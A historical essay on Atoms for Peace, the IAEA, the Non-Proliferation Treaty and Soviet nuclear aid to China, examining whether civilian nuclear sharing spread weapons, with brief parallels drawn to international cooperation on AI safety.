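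He then proposed that the governments "principally involved", including the Soviet Union, hand over some of their uranium and fissile material to a new international agency. The agency would work like a bank, guarding the governments' deposits in storage designed to resist seizure. Its experts would allot the material to medicine, agriculture and, in particular, generating electricity in "the power-starved areas of the world". Nobody could build bombs with material in the bank or in a power reactor, so continued deposits would gradually reduce military stocks.

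Eisenhower expected the first deposits to be small. He accepted this because the plan could start without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" that came with any attempt at worldwide inspection, a problem the Baruch Plan had run into. Each government would decide how much to give, and nobody would count what it kept.

Eisenhower said very little in his speech about the countries that would receive the material. He did not ask them to renounce nuclear weapons or admit inspectors. The exchange he proposed was between the nuclear powers, and other countries would simply benefit from it, though people now remember Atoms for Peace as an exchange of technology for restraint. American legislators and diplomats worked out the conditions for recipients later.

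### How the bank would have favoured the United States

Eisenhower left the size of each country's contribution to private talks. The size mattered a great deal because the United States had what he called "a great quantitative advantage". Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States had 1,000 units of fissile material and the Soviet Union had 100, a ratio of ten to one. If each deposited 50 units, the United States would have 950 left and the Soviet Union 50, a ratio of nineteen to one. Even if the United States deposited 200 units, four times as much as the Soviet Union, the ratio would rise to sixteen to one.

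More generally, if the two stockpiles are *A* and *B* and the deposits are *a* and *b*, the American lead after the deposits is (*A* − *a*)/(*B* − *b*). This is larger than *A*/*B* whenever *a*/*b* is smaller than *A*/*B*. In the example, the United States could give up to ten times as much as the Soviet Union without reducing its relative lead. The Soviet contribution would also be worth more to Washington than its size suggests, because American planners were worried about the number of bombs that could reach American cities.

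Eisenhower knew about this advantage. In his memoirs he described the idea as donations "from our then unequaled stockpile to a common fund for peaceful purposes". But both countries were still producing fissile material, and he acknowledged in the speech that the American stockpile was growing daily. Small deposits would only have slowed that growth. The plan didn't require inspections, so neither government could have checked how much the other had left or known how the balance had changed.

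### Why he made the offer

David Fischer, who helped negotiate the IAEA's founding Statute and became one of the agency's directors in 1957, traced the origins of the speech in a history the IAEA published in 1997. In April 1952 the State Department appointed a panel under J. Robert Oppenheimer to advise on nuclear policy. The panel feared that the Soviet Union might soon be able to destroy 100 key industrial targets in American cities. It recommended that the president tell the public much more about the arms race, and that the two powers limit their arsenals and bomber fleets so that neither had to fear a knockout blow.

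Eisenhower seems to have been sincere about arms control. He told Lewis Strauss, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that his chief concern was to find "some new approach to the disarming of atomic energy". He came up with the idea of a common pool of material in September 1953. By then, American officials had concluded that it was too late to verify whether either side had hidden bombs or material, so a plan that worked without verification was appealing. However, Strauss's recollection and Eisenhower's own account come from memoirs published in 1962 and 1963, when both men had reason to present the offer in a good light.

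The drafting of the speech is evidence that Eisenhower also wanted to reassure people about a growing arsenal. He asked his chief speech writer, C.D. Jackson, to present the panel's message to the public, and Jackson's first drafts described little besides the Soviet threat and atomic catastrophe. According to Fischer, it then seemed essential to offer some hope. The fuel bank was a later addition. The *Draft of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" Address to the United Nations* (1953), dated 28 November and marked Top Secret, has extensive handwritten changes, which shows that the administration was still revising the text shortly before the speech. Eisenhower told the General Assembly that he had originally planned to say much of this to the American people. He also reported that atomic weapons had "virtually achieved conventional status" in the American armed forces, which audiences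 would have found harder to accept without the offer that followed.

Propaganda is harder to separate from reassurance, but one of Eisenhower's stated aims was to show people everywhere that the great powers cared more about human aspirations than about armaments. After the Soviet Union rejected the plan, the administration told Moscow on 1 May 1954 that it would create the agency with or without Soviet participation. Deposits from the United States and its allies alone could not have reduced the Soviet stockpile, so by then Washington must have had other reasons to continue.

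Some of those reasons were commercial and diplomatic. Fischer notes that American companies were beginning to fear losing markets to the British and Canadians. In the debates on the 1954 Atomic Energy Act, Senator John Pastore argued that if the Soviet Union took the lead in bringing atomic energy to Asia, "we shall have lost the battle". American officials later valued the programme as a way to strengthen ties with Western Europe. Both arguments came after the speech, so alliance leadership explains the programme that followed better than it explains the speech.

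### From a proposal to a programme

The Soviet government at first dismissed the bank and insisted that all countries renounce nuclear weapons before discussing anything else. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov also told John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, that the plan would spread stockpiles of weapon-grade material around the world. Dulles doubted this, and Gerard Smith, one of his officials, had to explain to him that Molotov was better informed. When the Soviets later asked how Washington would stop such a spread, the Americans could answer only that "ways could be found".

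In November 1954 the American ambassador to the United Nations, Henry Cabot Lodge, told the General Assembly that the agency might do better to act as a clearing house than to hold fissile material. It would match countries that wanted reactors or fuel with countries willing to supply them. The original purpose of the bank had been to draw down military stocks, which a clearing house would not have to do.

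Meanwhile, Congress had rewritten the law that kept American nuclear technology within the country. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own and run reactors under licence, and it let the government share civilian technology with other countries under "agreements for cooperation". The other government had to guarantee that it would not use what it received for nuclear weapons or any other military purpose, and that it would not pass the material on without permission. Eisenhower's speech had not included this condition. Each agreement also went to Congress before it took effect.

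The United States signed its first agreement under the Act with Turkey in May 1955, and by the end of 1959 it had agreements with 42 countries. The Soviet Union, which had begun its own programme, had 26 by 1968. The usual offer was fuel and a research reactor, which is a small reactor that produces neutrons for experiments, medical isotopes and training. Japan, one of the larger customers, had two large reactors of American origin and 11 smaller reactors and experimental assemblies by 1963.

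Training was a large part of the programme because most recipients had few nuclear specialists. Thirteen IAEA member states offered a total of 140 fellowships through the agency in 1958, and the United States promised $125,000 towards a fellowship fund. The following year, the agency began a full technical assistance programme, with courses, visiting experts and equipment as well as fellowships. By the mid-1990s this programme was worth about $60 million a year.

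Many governments formed their expectations of nuclear energy at a United Nations conference in Geneva in August 1955, held at Washington's suggestion. About 1,500 delegates attended and submitted more than 1,000 scientific papers. Fischer describes a mood of "competitive declassification", in which countries tried to impress one another by publishing what they had kept secret. France published its method for separating plutonium from spent fuel. Afterwards, the only nuclear technologies still secret were uranium enrichment and bomb design.

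The conference persuaded many governments to start nuclear programmes, partly because the forecasts were optimistic. Strauss had predicted a year earlier that the next generation would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter". Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist who presided over the conference, expected scientists to master controlled fusion within two decades. Optimism about cheap nuclear power was already fading at a second Geneva conference in 1958, but by then the plutonium papers were public and the agreements were in force.

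### An agency that promotes and controls

The Soviet Union joined the negotiations over the new agency in July 1955. Eight Western countries and uranium producers had already drafted a Statute, which they then revised with the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil. A conference of 82 states approved the result in October 1956, and the IAEA came into existence on 29 July 1957.

The IAEA's Statute requires it to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to try to ensure that nobody uses its help for military purposes. Roehrlich's *Inspectors for Peace* (2022) is the first comprehensive independent history of the agency. Its publisher calls this combination of duties a "paradoxical mission", since spreading nuclear materials and knowledge may help new nuclear-armed states to emerge. The book is a useful complement to Fischer, who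 was writing about his former employer. Roehrlich worked extensively in the agency's archives, according to VCDNP's account of a talk she gave (*Inspectors for Peace*, 2023).

American officials faced the same contradiction between promotion and control while preparing for the 1956 conference. The Atomic Energy Commission's official historians wrote that "the success of the one tended to hurt the cause of the other". There were serious doubts that inspection would work at all. One task force concluded that a single medium-sized chemical plant, probably one for separating plutonium, would need 40 full-time inspectors. John Hall, who ran the Commission's international division, asked whether the United States should abandon Atoms for Peace.

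Hall decided that the United States should not withdraw, because that would embarrass Eisenhower and leave the market to suppliers who cared less about the danger. The second argument was reasonable in 1956, when Britain, Canada, France and the Soviet Union could all supply nuclear technology. But it justified American exports only if American conditions were stricter than other suppliers' and the exports mostly replaced foreign sales. An American reactor in a country that would otherwise have had none still spread the technology further.

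The countries that expected help objected to the controls. India opposed safeguards on natural uranium, which it planned to use in its CIRUS research reactor, because they would favour countries with uranium of their own. It also opposed the principle that safeguards on nuclear material should extend to anything a reactor later made from it. Under that principle, a country that once asked the agency for help would never be free of inspectors. Bhabha complained that "23 gentlemen in Vienna", the members of the agency's Board of Governors, would dominate the countries they assisted, and several developing countries compared the controls to colonialism.

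The United States and its allies kept most of the inspection powers in the Statute, but India succeeded in limiting them to whatever was "relevant to the project or arrangement". A country could also join the agency without accepting any inspections, since membership alone obliged it only to pay its share of the costs. The agency could inspect projects it had assisted, and supply agreements between countries if the parties asked.

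Thailand, with evident American encouragement, proposed one more clause, which would let any state invite inspectors to check its own nuclear activities. Some delegates thought this naive because they could not imagine a government volunteering for safeguards. The conference accepted the clause anyway, and it later became a legal basis for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Why the fuel bank stayed almost empty

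The Statute still allowed for a bank, because the Soviet Union had joined the negotiations. The United States promised the agency 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and offered to match whatever other countries contributed before July 1960. The Soviet Union promised 50 kilograms and Britain 20. Deliveries in those proportions would have reduced the relative American lead unless the American stockpile was more than a hundred times the size of the Soviet one. So by this time the United States was probably not trying to use the bank to gain an advantage over the Soviet Union.

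Apart from tiny amounts, none of this material went to the agency in Vienna, which built no storage for it and recruited no guards. Fischer blames this partly on members of Congress, who preferred direct agreements because they could choose who received American material and keep it away from the Soviet Union and its allies. Buyers also found it simpler, and no more expensive, to deal directly with the supplier. And nuclear power grew much more slowly than expected in 1955, so there was little demand for fuel from a bank.

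The agency did little even as a broker. Mexico and Yugoslavia each bought an American power reactor through it, probably because they did not want to be seen buying directly from a superpower. The manufacturers shipped the reactors straight to the customers, and the agency's role was nominal.

The idea of a bank returned much later with a different purpose. Rauf (2015) reports that in August 2015 the IAEA and Kazakhstan agreed to set up a bank of low-enriched uranium, which the agency would own and run. The bank is meant to assure countries of a fuel supply, and its uranium is not enriched enough for a bomb. Eisenhower's bank was supposed to take material away from the nuclear powers' weapons programmes, but no government has ever used the IAEA that way on a significant scale.

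### How weak the early inspections were

International inspection began years after the sharing did. The agency's Board of Governors held 25 meetings on whether to recruit the first staff for a safeguards division. In June 1958 India, with Soviet support, proposed that the agency go without the division for the time being, and the Board rejected the proposal by 17 votes to 6. The agency first applied safeguards in 1959, to three tons of natural uranium that Canada had supplied for a research reactor in Japan. The two governments arranged this partly to break the deadlock in the Board. The first actual inspection took place in 1962, to verify the design of a small research reactor in Norway. By then American agreements had been in force for seven years, with only American inspectors to check compliance.

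The agency's first general rules, adopted in 1961, covered only reactors that produced less than 100 megawatts of heat. Inspectors normally had to give at least a week's notice, with their names and the items they wanted to see. The host government could refuse a particular inspector, decide which routes the inspectors took and have its own officials accompany them. Fischer recalls that many governments were shocked at the idea of letting foreigners into their most advanced laboratories, especially since the nuclear-armed states were exempt.

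The United States weakened the agency further in 1958, when it agreed to supply reactors and fuel to Euratom, the nuclear organisation of six West European countries, and to let Euratom inspect its own members. Sterling Cole, the American who headed the IAEA, protested to Eisenhower. Robert McKinney, the American representative on the Board, warned that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". The State Department and Eisenhower overruled them, mainly because they wanted to strengthen Western Europe and bind West Germany to it. The decision kept the agency's inspectors out of most of Western Europe until 1978. This was the clearest case in these years of the American government putting its alliances ahead of international control.

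Safeguards improved after June 1963, when the Soviet Union unexpectedly began to support them. Over the next five years the IAEA's Board extended the rules to large reactors, plants that separate plutonium and plants that make fuel. The United States also decided that IAEA inspectors should replace its own under new and amended agreements, except those with Euratom. Every partner except Japan objected at first. They were on friendly terms with the American inspectors, while an IAEA inspector might come from a hostile country. But many agreements were due for amendment and the partners still needed American supplies, so they gave way. By June 1970 the Board had approved safeguards agreements with 32 states, covering 68 research reactors and 10 power reactors.

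This episode is good evidence that a supplier can use its control over supplies to persuade governments to accept inspectors they do not want. But these governments had already promised not to use American technology for weapons and were only accepting different inspectors to check that promise, so the episode does not show that dependence on supplies would make a government give up a bomb it wanted. Fischer believes that most countries that could build a bomb refrain for political reasons. Some have the protection of an ally, and others would be in more danger if they had nuclear weapons.

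The early safeguards also left a large gap. Inspectors checked only particular reactors or shipments of fuel, so a country could run another reactor that nobody inspected. Suppliers did not always ask for inspections either. In 1962 and 1963, Israel and South Africa notified the agency of deliveries to Israel totalling ten tonnes of uranium oxide. Israel promised to use the material peacefully, but it was not placed under safeguards.

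### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty made the bargain general

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, applied the conditions to countries instead of shipments. In Article II, members without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. Article III requires these members to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, including material they produce themselves. It also forbids all members to export nuclear material, or the special equipment for making it, to any country without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards.

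In return, Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits all members, including the five nuclear-armed ones, to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but the IAEA doesn't verify that they do. The nuclear-armed members later offered to place some of their civilian activities under safeguards, though the treaty does not require them to. Fischer points out that the Soviet Union proposed a similar system of reports and inspections in June 1947, except that it would also have applied to the United States and the Soviet Union. Washington and its allies rejected it as inadequate.

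A committee of 48 states took eight months to work out how the new inspections would operate. Each government keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check them with their own measurements. The West European governments and Japan would not ratify the treaty until they knew what inspectors would be allowed to do. Euratom's representatives secured limits on routine inspections, which would concentrate on "strategic points" agreed in advance. These inspections covered only material at places the government had declared. The agency could request a special inspection if it suspected something else, but routine inspections would not reveal a secret plant.

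For the treaty's first 25 years, countries that stayed out of it could also sometimes continue to import civilian nuclear technology under the older safeguards, which covered particular plants rather than a country's entire nuclear programme. At the end of 1995 those safeguards still applied to plants in India, Israel, Pakistan and Cuba. The Nautilus Institute's *International Regulation of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (1997) reports that all the major suppliers accepted safeguards on the entire programme as a condition of trade at a treaty conference in 1995, and that the IAEA had spent the preceding years strengthening its ability to deal with secret activities.

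The name Atoms for Peace therefore covers several different arrangements, with different terms:

| | Who gave what | On what condition | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower's proposal, 1953 | The nuclear powers would give uranium and fissile material to an agency, which would allot it to other countries | Peaceful use, with no further terms for recipients | Eisenhower named no inspectors |
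| American agreements, from 1955 | The United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training | No military use of what the recipient received | American inspectors, and from the 1960s increasingly the IAEA; Euratom inspected its own members |
| IAEA projects, from 1957 | The agency supplied materials or equipment, or arranged for a member to do so | No military use of the project | The IAEA, for that project only |
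| Non-Proliferation Treaty, from 1970 | Members promised to share civilian technology, and to negotiate on disarmament | Members without nuclear weapons renounced them and accepted safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material | The IAEA, alongside Euratom in its member countries; nobody for the disarmament promise |

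## Soviet nuclear aid, and sharing between rivals

The Soviet Union began sharing nuclear technology in 1955, less than a year after publicly rejecting Eisenhower's plan. It soon went further than the United States, promising China a sample atomic bomb in 1957. It later broke that promise, and China tested its own bomb in 1964. As suppliers, the two superpowers competed for influence in the 1950s and agreed on export rules in the 1970s. They also sometimes exchanged ideas about how to keep nuclear weapons safe.

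### Moscow's objections to the atomic pool

In December 1953 Moscow agreed to discuss Eisenhower's plan, but it also wanted to discuss an unconditional promise not to use nuclear weapons, according to an American chronology in the archive of the advocacy group ICAAD. Dulles gave the Soviet ambassador a suggested approach to the talks on 11 January 1954, according to an American history held by the National Security Archive. At the end of that month, Molotov handed Dulles a draft declaration against using the weapons, which called on other countries to join, as Dulles reported to the U.S. State Department in a telegram from Berlin. Such a promise would have suited Moscow, because the United States relied on nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet army.

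The Soviet Union rejected the pool privately in a note on 27 April and publicly in its newspaper *Pravda* on 29 May. According to CIA's *Pravda Article on Atomic Pool Proposal*, the reasons were that the plan would place only a small quantity of atomic material under international control and that a ban on atomic weapons had to come first. The complaint about quantity was sound, since Eisenhower expected the early deposits to be small.

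Molotov's warning that the plan would spread weapon-grade material was also sound, since a power reactor makes plutonium whatever its owner intends. Planners at the U.S. State Department conceded in an internal paper that if power reactors became common, there would be "substantial amounts of fissionable material spread around". They hoped three things would limit the danger: reactors were expensive, a government would need special facilities to process the fuel, and a country that depended on a reactor for electricity could not easily divert its fuel. But the superpowers mostly gave away small research reactors, which cost much less and supplied no electricity. The main protection was that these reactors made very little plutonium.

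Despite this warning, the Soviet government announced on 17 January 1955 that it would help China and several East European countries with nuclear science and industry. It offered experimental reactors, designs for particle accelerators, equipment and fissile material. The United States had changed its law to permit such sharing five months earlier, so the Soviet government may not have wanted the Americans to be the only ones offering help. An American paper in ICAAD's archive describes the two countries' cooperation on the 1955 Geneva conference as a success, but adds that their motives probably differed.

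### Peaceful aid to a country that wanted a bomb

*Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) reconstructs the Chinese case from Chinese and Russian archives and interviews with participants. Stalin had offered China the protection of Soviet nuclear weapons, but no help in building its own. When his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, visited Beijing in October 1954, the Chinese leader Mao Zedong expressed interest in nuclear weapons and said he hoped for Soviet help. Khrushchev, surprised, replied that China already had Soviet protection and should spend its money on economic growth. He offered a small research reactor instead.

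On 15 January 1955 the Chinese leadership approved a nuclear weapons programme at a secret meeting. Two days later the Soviet Union announced its peaceful nuclear aid. In April the two governments agreed that the Soviet Union would supply a reactor, a cyclotron (a machine that accelerates particles for experiments), nuclear fuel and training. Soviet geologists also helped look for uranium in China, and the Soviet Union could buy any uranium that China did not need.

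Soviet officials had good reason to know that China wanted a bomb. Ivan Arkhipov, who led the Soviet specialists in China, recalled in his memoirs that the Chinese repeatedly said their main purpose was to learn how to extract material for one. The Soviet side did not respond. Shen and Xia mention no inspections to keep the aid peaceful.

Much of the aid was training. In March 1956 eleven socialist countries founded a joint nuclear research institute at Dubna, near Moscow. The Soviet Union paid half the costs and China a fifth. Several leading Chinese physicists worked there, and one of them, Wang Ganchang, became its vice director. In May 1957 the Soviet physicist Evgeny Vorobyev arrived at the Institute of Physics in Beijing with about a dozen colleagues. The institute then had about 60 nuclear physicists. By the time he left in November 1959 the figure was 6,000, a number so large that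 it probably includes technicians and other staff.

The reactor and cyclotron were working by 1958. The reactor produced about 7 megawatts of heat, and Chinese scientists extracted a small amount of plutonium with Soviet help. As a rule of thumb, such a reactor makes at most about one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. Running nonstop, it could have made about 2.5 kilograms a year, so it would have taken more than three years to make the roughly eight kilograms needed for one weapon. The people who trained on it therefore probably helped the Chinese weapons programme more than its plutonium did.

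### The promise of a sample bomb

Khrushchev faced a dilemma over giving China more direct help. He wanted China to support his call for an end to nuclear tests, but China expected nuclear aid in return, and a Chinese weapons programme would undermine the talks. In 1956 he agreed to train Chinese missile specialists but not to help China build a missile industry.

In June 1957 Khrushchev survived an attempt by senior colleagues to remove him. He sent an envoy to Beijing to ask for Mao's support, and Mao gave it. Within weeks Moscow told China that it was willing to help with weapons. In an agreement signed on 15 October, the Soviet Union promised to provide a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, sell China equipment for a uranium enrichment plant, and supply the uranium gas to start the plant. It also promised to provide missiles and help design a test site.

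Shen and Xia believe that Khrushchev was repaying Mao for his support. An earlier historian, Victor Gobarev, put more weight on Khrushchev's romantic belief in world revolution. The timing favours Shen and Xia's explanation, though it is still an inference about Khrushchev's motives. He made concessions in 1954 and 1957, when he was politically weak, but held back on missiles in 1956, and his ideology had presumably not changed in between.

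China gave political support in return for Soviet nuclear aid. The Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations* says that until the late 1950s China publicly supported Soviet proposals on disarmament and non-proliferation while continuing its own weapons programme. Unlike the American agreements, this exchange did not limit what China could build.

The Soviet Union still withheld some technology. Its specialists could lecture only on a bomb design from 1951, and its leaders turned down a proposal to share a more advanced one. The R-2 missiles it delivered were obsolete in the Soviet armed forces. Some advisers had no instructions about what they could reveal and feared punishment, so they told the Chinese only what had already appeared in newspapers. Shen and Xia call Khrushchev's later claim that "we kept no secrets from them" an exaggeration.

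### Why Moscow stopped

In the summer of 1958, without consulting Moscow, China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the rival Chinese government on Taiwan. The United States supported Taiwan, so Khrushchev had to consider that Mao might draw him into a nuclear war. The Chinese also recovered an unexploded American Sidewinder missile and put off Soviet requests to examine it. When they handed it over months later, a crucial part of its heat-seeking system was missing.

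Khrushchev had assured China in April that the teaching model would come soon, but Soviet officials then delayed. They told the Chinese to build a secure storeroom, then said the finished one was not secure enough. According to a Russian oral history, the model sat under guard in sealed railway wagons for about half a year, pending orders. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership wrote to Beijing that it was suspending delivery because news of the gift could wreck the test-ban talks in Geneva. The leadership proposed to reconsider in about two years and argued that China would lose no time, since it would need at least that long to produce the fissile material.

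Mao's attitude to nuclear war may also have worried Moscow. A Wilson Center publication quotes the Chinese ambassador, Liu Xiao, as saying in early 1955 that China could survive 100 million casualties. Soviet officials collected such remarks only after their advisers had left China in 1960. Aid kept growing after 1955, and it continued after Mao told a Moscow conference in November 1957 that half of mankind might die in a nuclear war and the rest would become socialist. The shelling of Jinmen better explains the change in Soviet policy, because it made Mao's attitude an immediate risk to the Soviet Union.

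Moscow meant the suspension as a warning and continued to send other military technology. But relations worsened after the two countries' leaders quarrelled in October 1959, and in the summer of 1960 the Soviet Union recalled all its nuclear specialists from China. The last ones left by 23 August. Most took their blueprints, but some left important documents with Chinese colleagues.

| | What the Soviet Union agreed to provide | What China had by August 1960 |
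|---|---|---|
| Research | A reactor and a cyclotron | Both, in working order |
| Enrichment | Equipment for a plant and uranium gas | A plant at Lanzhou whose installation specialists had just left |
| Sample bomb | A teaching model with blueprints | Neither |
| Missiles | Samples, documents and training | Older missiles and trained crews |
| Nuclear industry | 30 projects | Nine finished projects |

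### What the aid and its withdrawal contributed

China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. Shen and Xia conclude that it could not have done so that year without its six nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union, which covered everything from uranium mining to testing. They add that no other country would have given this help. A former Chinese vice minister recalled that more than 1,000 Soviet specialists took part, but the figure in Russian sources is 640.

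*Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* argues instead that Soviet help was guarded and in the long run a hindrance, and rejects the Soviet claim that this help saved China at least 15 years. It relies on research by the Chinese scholars Liu Yangqiong and Liu Jifeng, whom Shen and Xia also cite. Liu and Liu found that the Soviet Union held back technology for gaseous diffusion, the enrichment method used at Lanzhou, in which pumps force uranium gas through porous barriers that lighter molecules pass through slightly more easily. This was a serious gap because China's first bomb used enriched uranium rather than plutonium.

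Chinese engineers also lost time because of how the aid ended. They often had to restart projects from the beginning, and nine projects shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. But these losses show only that China would have moved faster if the help had continued. To show that the aid was a hindrance, one would have to compare what happened with how China would have done without any aid, starting with very few nuclear specialists and no enrichment equipment. The opposing 15-year claim requires the same comparison, and nobody knows how fast China would have progressed without aid.

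The withdrawal probably delayed the bomb, though Shen and Xia do not say by how much. In July 1959 Chinese leaders planned to spend eight years developing a bomb, but they needed little more than five. The main foundations were already in place, and anger at the refusal strengthened their resolve. They named the project "596", after the year and month of the Soviet letter. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, called the refusal a "blunder" because it came too late to stop the programme and left Moscow with no leverage.

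The Chinese case is poor evidence about civilian sharing alone, because the enrichment equipment came under an agreement on weapons and China had decided to build a bomb before the reactor arrived. But civilian aid did contribute trained people and working laboratories, which the Soviet Union could not take back when it withdrew its experts.

### Aid to other countries

Moscow gave its other partners less and kept more control over the fuel. It supplied research reactors to several East European countries and later built power stations for some of them. It provided the enriched fuel for the power stations and generally took it back once spent, so its customers did not accumulate plutonium. It did not build them industrial plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. These governments also depended on Moscow for their security, so their restraint cannot be attributed to the fuel rules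 alone.

Egypt received a 2-megawatt research reactor, which started up in 1961. Even at the rate used above for the Chinese reactor, it would have taken about eleven years to make eight kilograms of plutonium. North Korea took part in the Dubna institute, where its scientists could train, and started up a Soviet-supplied reactor of similar size in 1965. In 1985 it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty under Soviet pressure, in return for a promise of power reactors that it never received. This was much closer to Eisenhower's bargain than anything Moscow had asked of China. But Soviet control over fuel did not extend to the larger reactor North Korea was already building, which did not rely on Soviet fuel and whose spent fuel later gave it plutonium for bombs.

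### Competition between suppliers, and the export rules

Buyers who disliked a supplier's conditions could look for another supplier. If one country refuses to sell a plutonium plant and a second agrees, the first loses the sale and its influence over the buyer, and the plant gets built anyway. Each supplier therefore has a reason to relax its own rules, even though all of them might prefer strict rules for everyone. Hall used this reasoning in 1956 to defend American exports.

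Competition became more serious in the 1970s, when Western Europe had reactors and fuel technology to sell. The United States would not sell Brazil plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. In 1975 West Germany agreed to provide both, along with up to eight power reactors. France agreed to sell plutonium separation plants to South Korea and Pakistan, but American pressure kept either sale from being completed. These contracts included IAEA safeguards, so competition was by then weakening the limits on what suppliers would sell more than it was weakening inspection.

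Governments also competed for prestige. Hatz reports that Barnhart (2022) uses the Soviet-American space race to show how prestige drives technological competition, and suggests parallels with US-Chinese rivalry over AI. Senator Pastore's warning about Asia suggests that prestige can also push governments to share technology.

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The following year the United States, the Soviet Union and five other suppliers began meeting in London to agree on common export conditions. These meetings led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines, published in 1978, required safeguards on listed exports and a promise from buyers not to use them for nuclear explosives. They also called for restraint in selling enrichment and plutonium separation plants. Common rules reduced the advantage a supplier could gain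 by setting looser conditions, but they applied only to countries that joined.

Several interests brought the superpowers together. Moscow had seen its aid help China build a bomb, and it was particularly afraid of a West German one. The two countries also sold reactors mostly to their own allies, so neither lost much trade to the other by accepting the same rules. Boudreaux and colleagues, as summarised by Hatz, emphasise the military balance. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what a stable balance would be.

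### Sharing safety technology with a rival

Export rules kept technology away from third countries, but a government may want its rival to have some technology. A permissive action link is an electronic lock in a nuclear weapon that stops anyone from detonating it without the right code. The United States is safer if Russian warheads have locks that stop a rogue officer or a thief from setting them off. But explaining a lock in detail could reveal how American warheads work, or how to defeat the lock.

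Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) examines when the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union or Russia and with China, and when it failed to. According to Hatz, Ding finds that the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides matter most. Rivals can share a simple idea with little contact, but sharing a complex system requires close technical cooperation. Each side then risks exposing its secrets, so much more trust is needed.

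In the early 1960s, American officials publicly described the idea of locks on nuclear weapons, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would adopt it. Soviet engineers could then design their own locks without seeing an American warhead. By contrast, when American and Russian laboratories worked together in the 1990s to secure nuclear material at Russian sites, they needed visits and detailed discussion. Chinese scientists asked about the locks in the same decade, but the United States did not share the technology. Exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories ended amid allegations that China had stolen American warhead designs.

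With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effect of trust from other causes. Russia was short of money in the 1990s and the United States paid for much of the work, which gave Russian officials a reason to cooperate even if they remained suspicious. Complexity is easier to judge in advance than trust, so it may be the more useful part of Ding's finding.

Hatz reports that Ding draws lessons for AI safety cooperation, including for proposals to build "permissive action links for AI". If Ding's pattern holds, rival developers could warn each other about a dangerous behaviour, or describe a test for it, without much trust. Helping a rival build a lock into its models or chips would be much harder, because the engineers would need to know how those systems work. Some methods that make an AI model safer also make it more useful, so a company that shares them may strengthen a competitor. The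 designers of warhead locks did not have this problem, because a lock does not make a bomb more powerful.

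## Whether sharing civilian nuclear technology spread the bomb

The United States, the Soviet Union and other suppliers shared civilian nuclear technology with dozens of countries. Most recipients never tried to build a bomb, but a few did, and some of those used what they had received. People who argue about how much the sharing helped spread the bomb often confuse three claims.

Critics say that aid gave states the material, equipment and trained people needed to build a bomb. They also say that it made some states want one, because a nuclear establishment may lobby for weapons to increase its budget and prestige, or because a bomb is tempting when it is easy to build. Defenders reply that aid gave suppliers influence, since a country that relies on foreign fuel and equipment could lose them if it starts a weapons programme. Both sides could be right, because aid might have brought many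 countries closer to being able to build a bomb while making most of them less likely to do so.

### India's CIRUS reactor

In April 1956 Canada agreed to help India build a research reactor called CIRUS, which produced 40 megawatts of heat from natural uranium. The United States sold India 21 tons of heavy water for it. India promised both countries that it would use what it received only for peaceful purposes. Neither agreement provided for inspections, and the IAEA did not exist yet.

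CIRUS started up in 1960. At the rate used above for the Soviet-supplied reactor in China, it could produce almost 15 kilograms of plutonium a year, about six times as much as that reactor. In 1964, India finished a plant, designed with help from an American company, to separate the plutonium. More than a thousand Indian scientists and engineers trained at American nuclear sites between 1955 and 1974.

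In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device underground, using plutonium from CIRUS. It called the device a "peaceful nuclear explosive" and insisted that it had kept its promise. American scientists had proposed digging harbours and canals with nuclear explosions, so the argument was more plausible then than it sounds now. But Canada had warned India in 1971 that it would reconsider its nuclear aid if India carried out such a test. Canada suspended the aid within days of the explosion and later ended it. India went on running CIRUS until 2010.

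India is the clearest case of civilian aid helping a country build a bomb. The evidence that aid also made India want one is weaker. Homi Bhabha, who ran India's civilian programme, lobbied for nuclear explosives, and in October 1964 he claimed on the radio that a ten-kiloton device would cost only about $350,000. But China had tested its first bomb earlier that month, and Indian leaders allowed preliminary work on explosives only after that test.

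### A reactor in Tehran and trained scientists in Pakistan

Under a 1957 agreement, the United States supplied Iran with a 5-megawatt research reactor, which started up in Tehran in 1967. Iran promised to use it peacefully, and the IAEA inspected it. The original fuel was highly enriched uranium, but Iran received only about five kilograms, too little for a bomb. This type of fuel also contains little uranium-238, so it produces hardly any plutonium.

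After the 1979 revolution the United States stopped supplying fuel, and Argentina later converted the reactor to use uranium enriched to just under 20%. Between 1988 and 1993 Iranian scientists secretly irradiated uranium in the reactor and separated well under a gram of plutonium from it. In 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to almost 20%, saying it needed the fuel for this reactor. Reaching that level takes most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. The American reactor therefore gave Iran some laboratory experience and, four decades later, a pretext for higher enrichment, but Iran's ability to enrich uranium came from centrifuge technology supplied by Pakistan.

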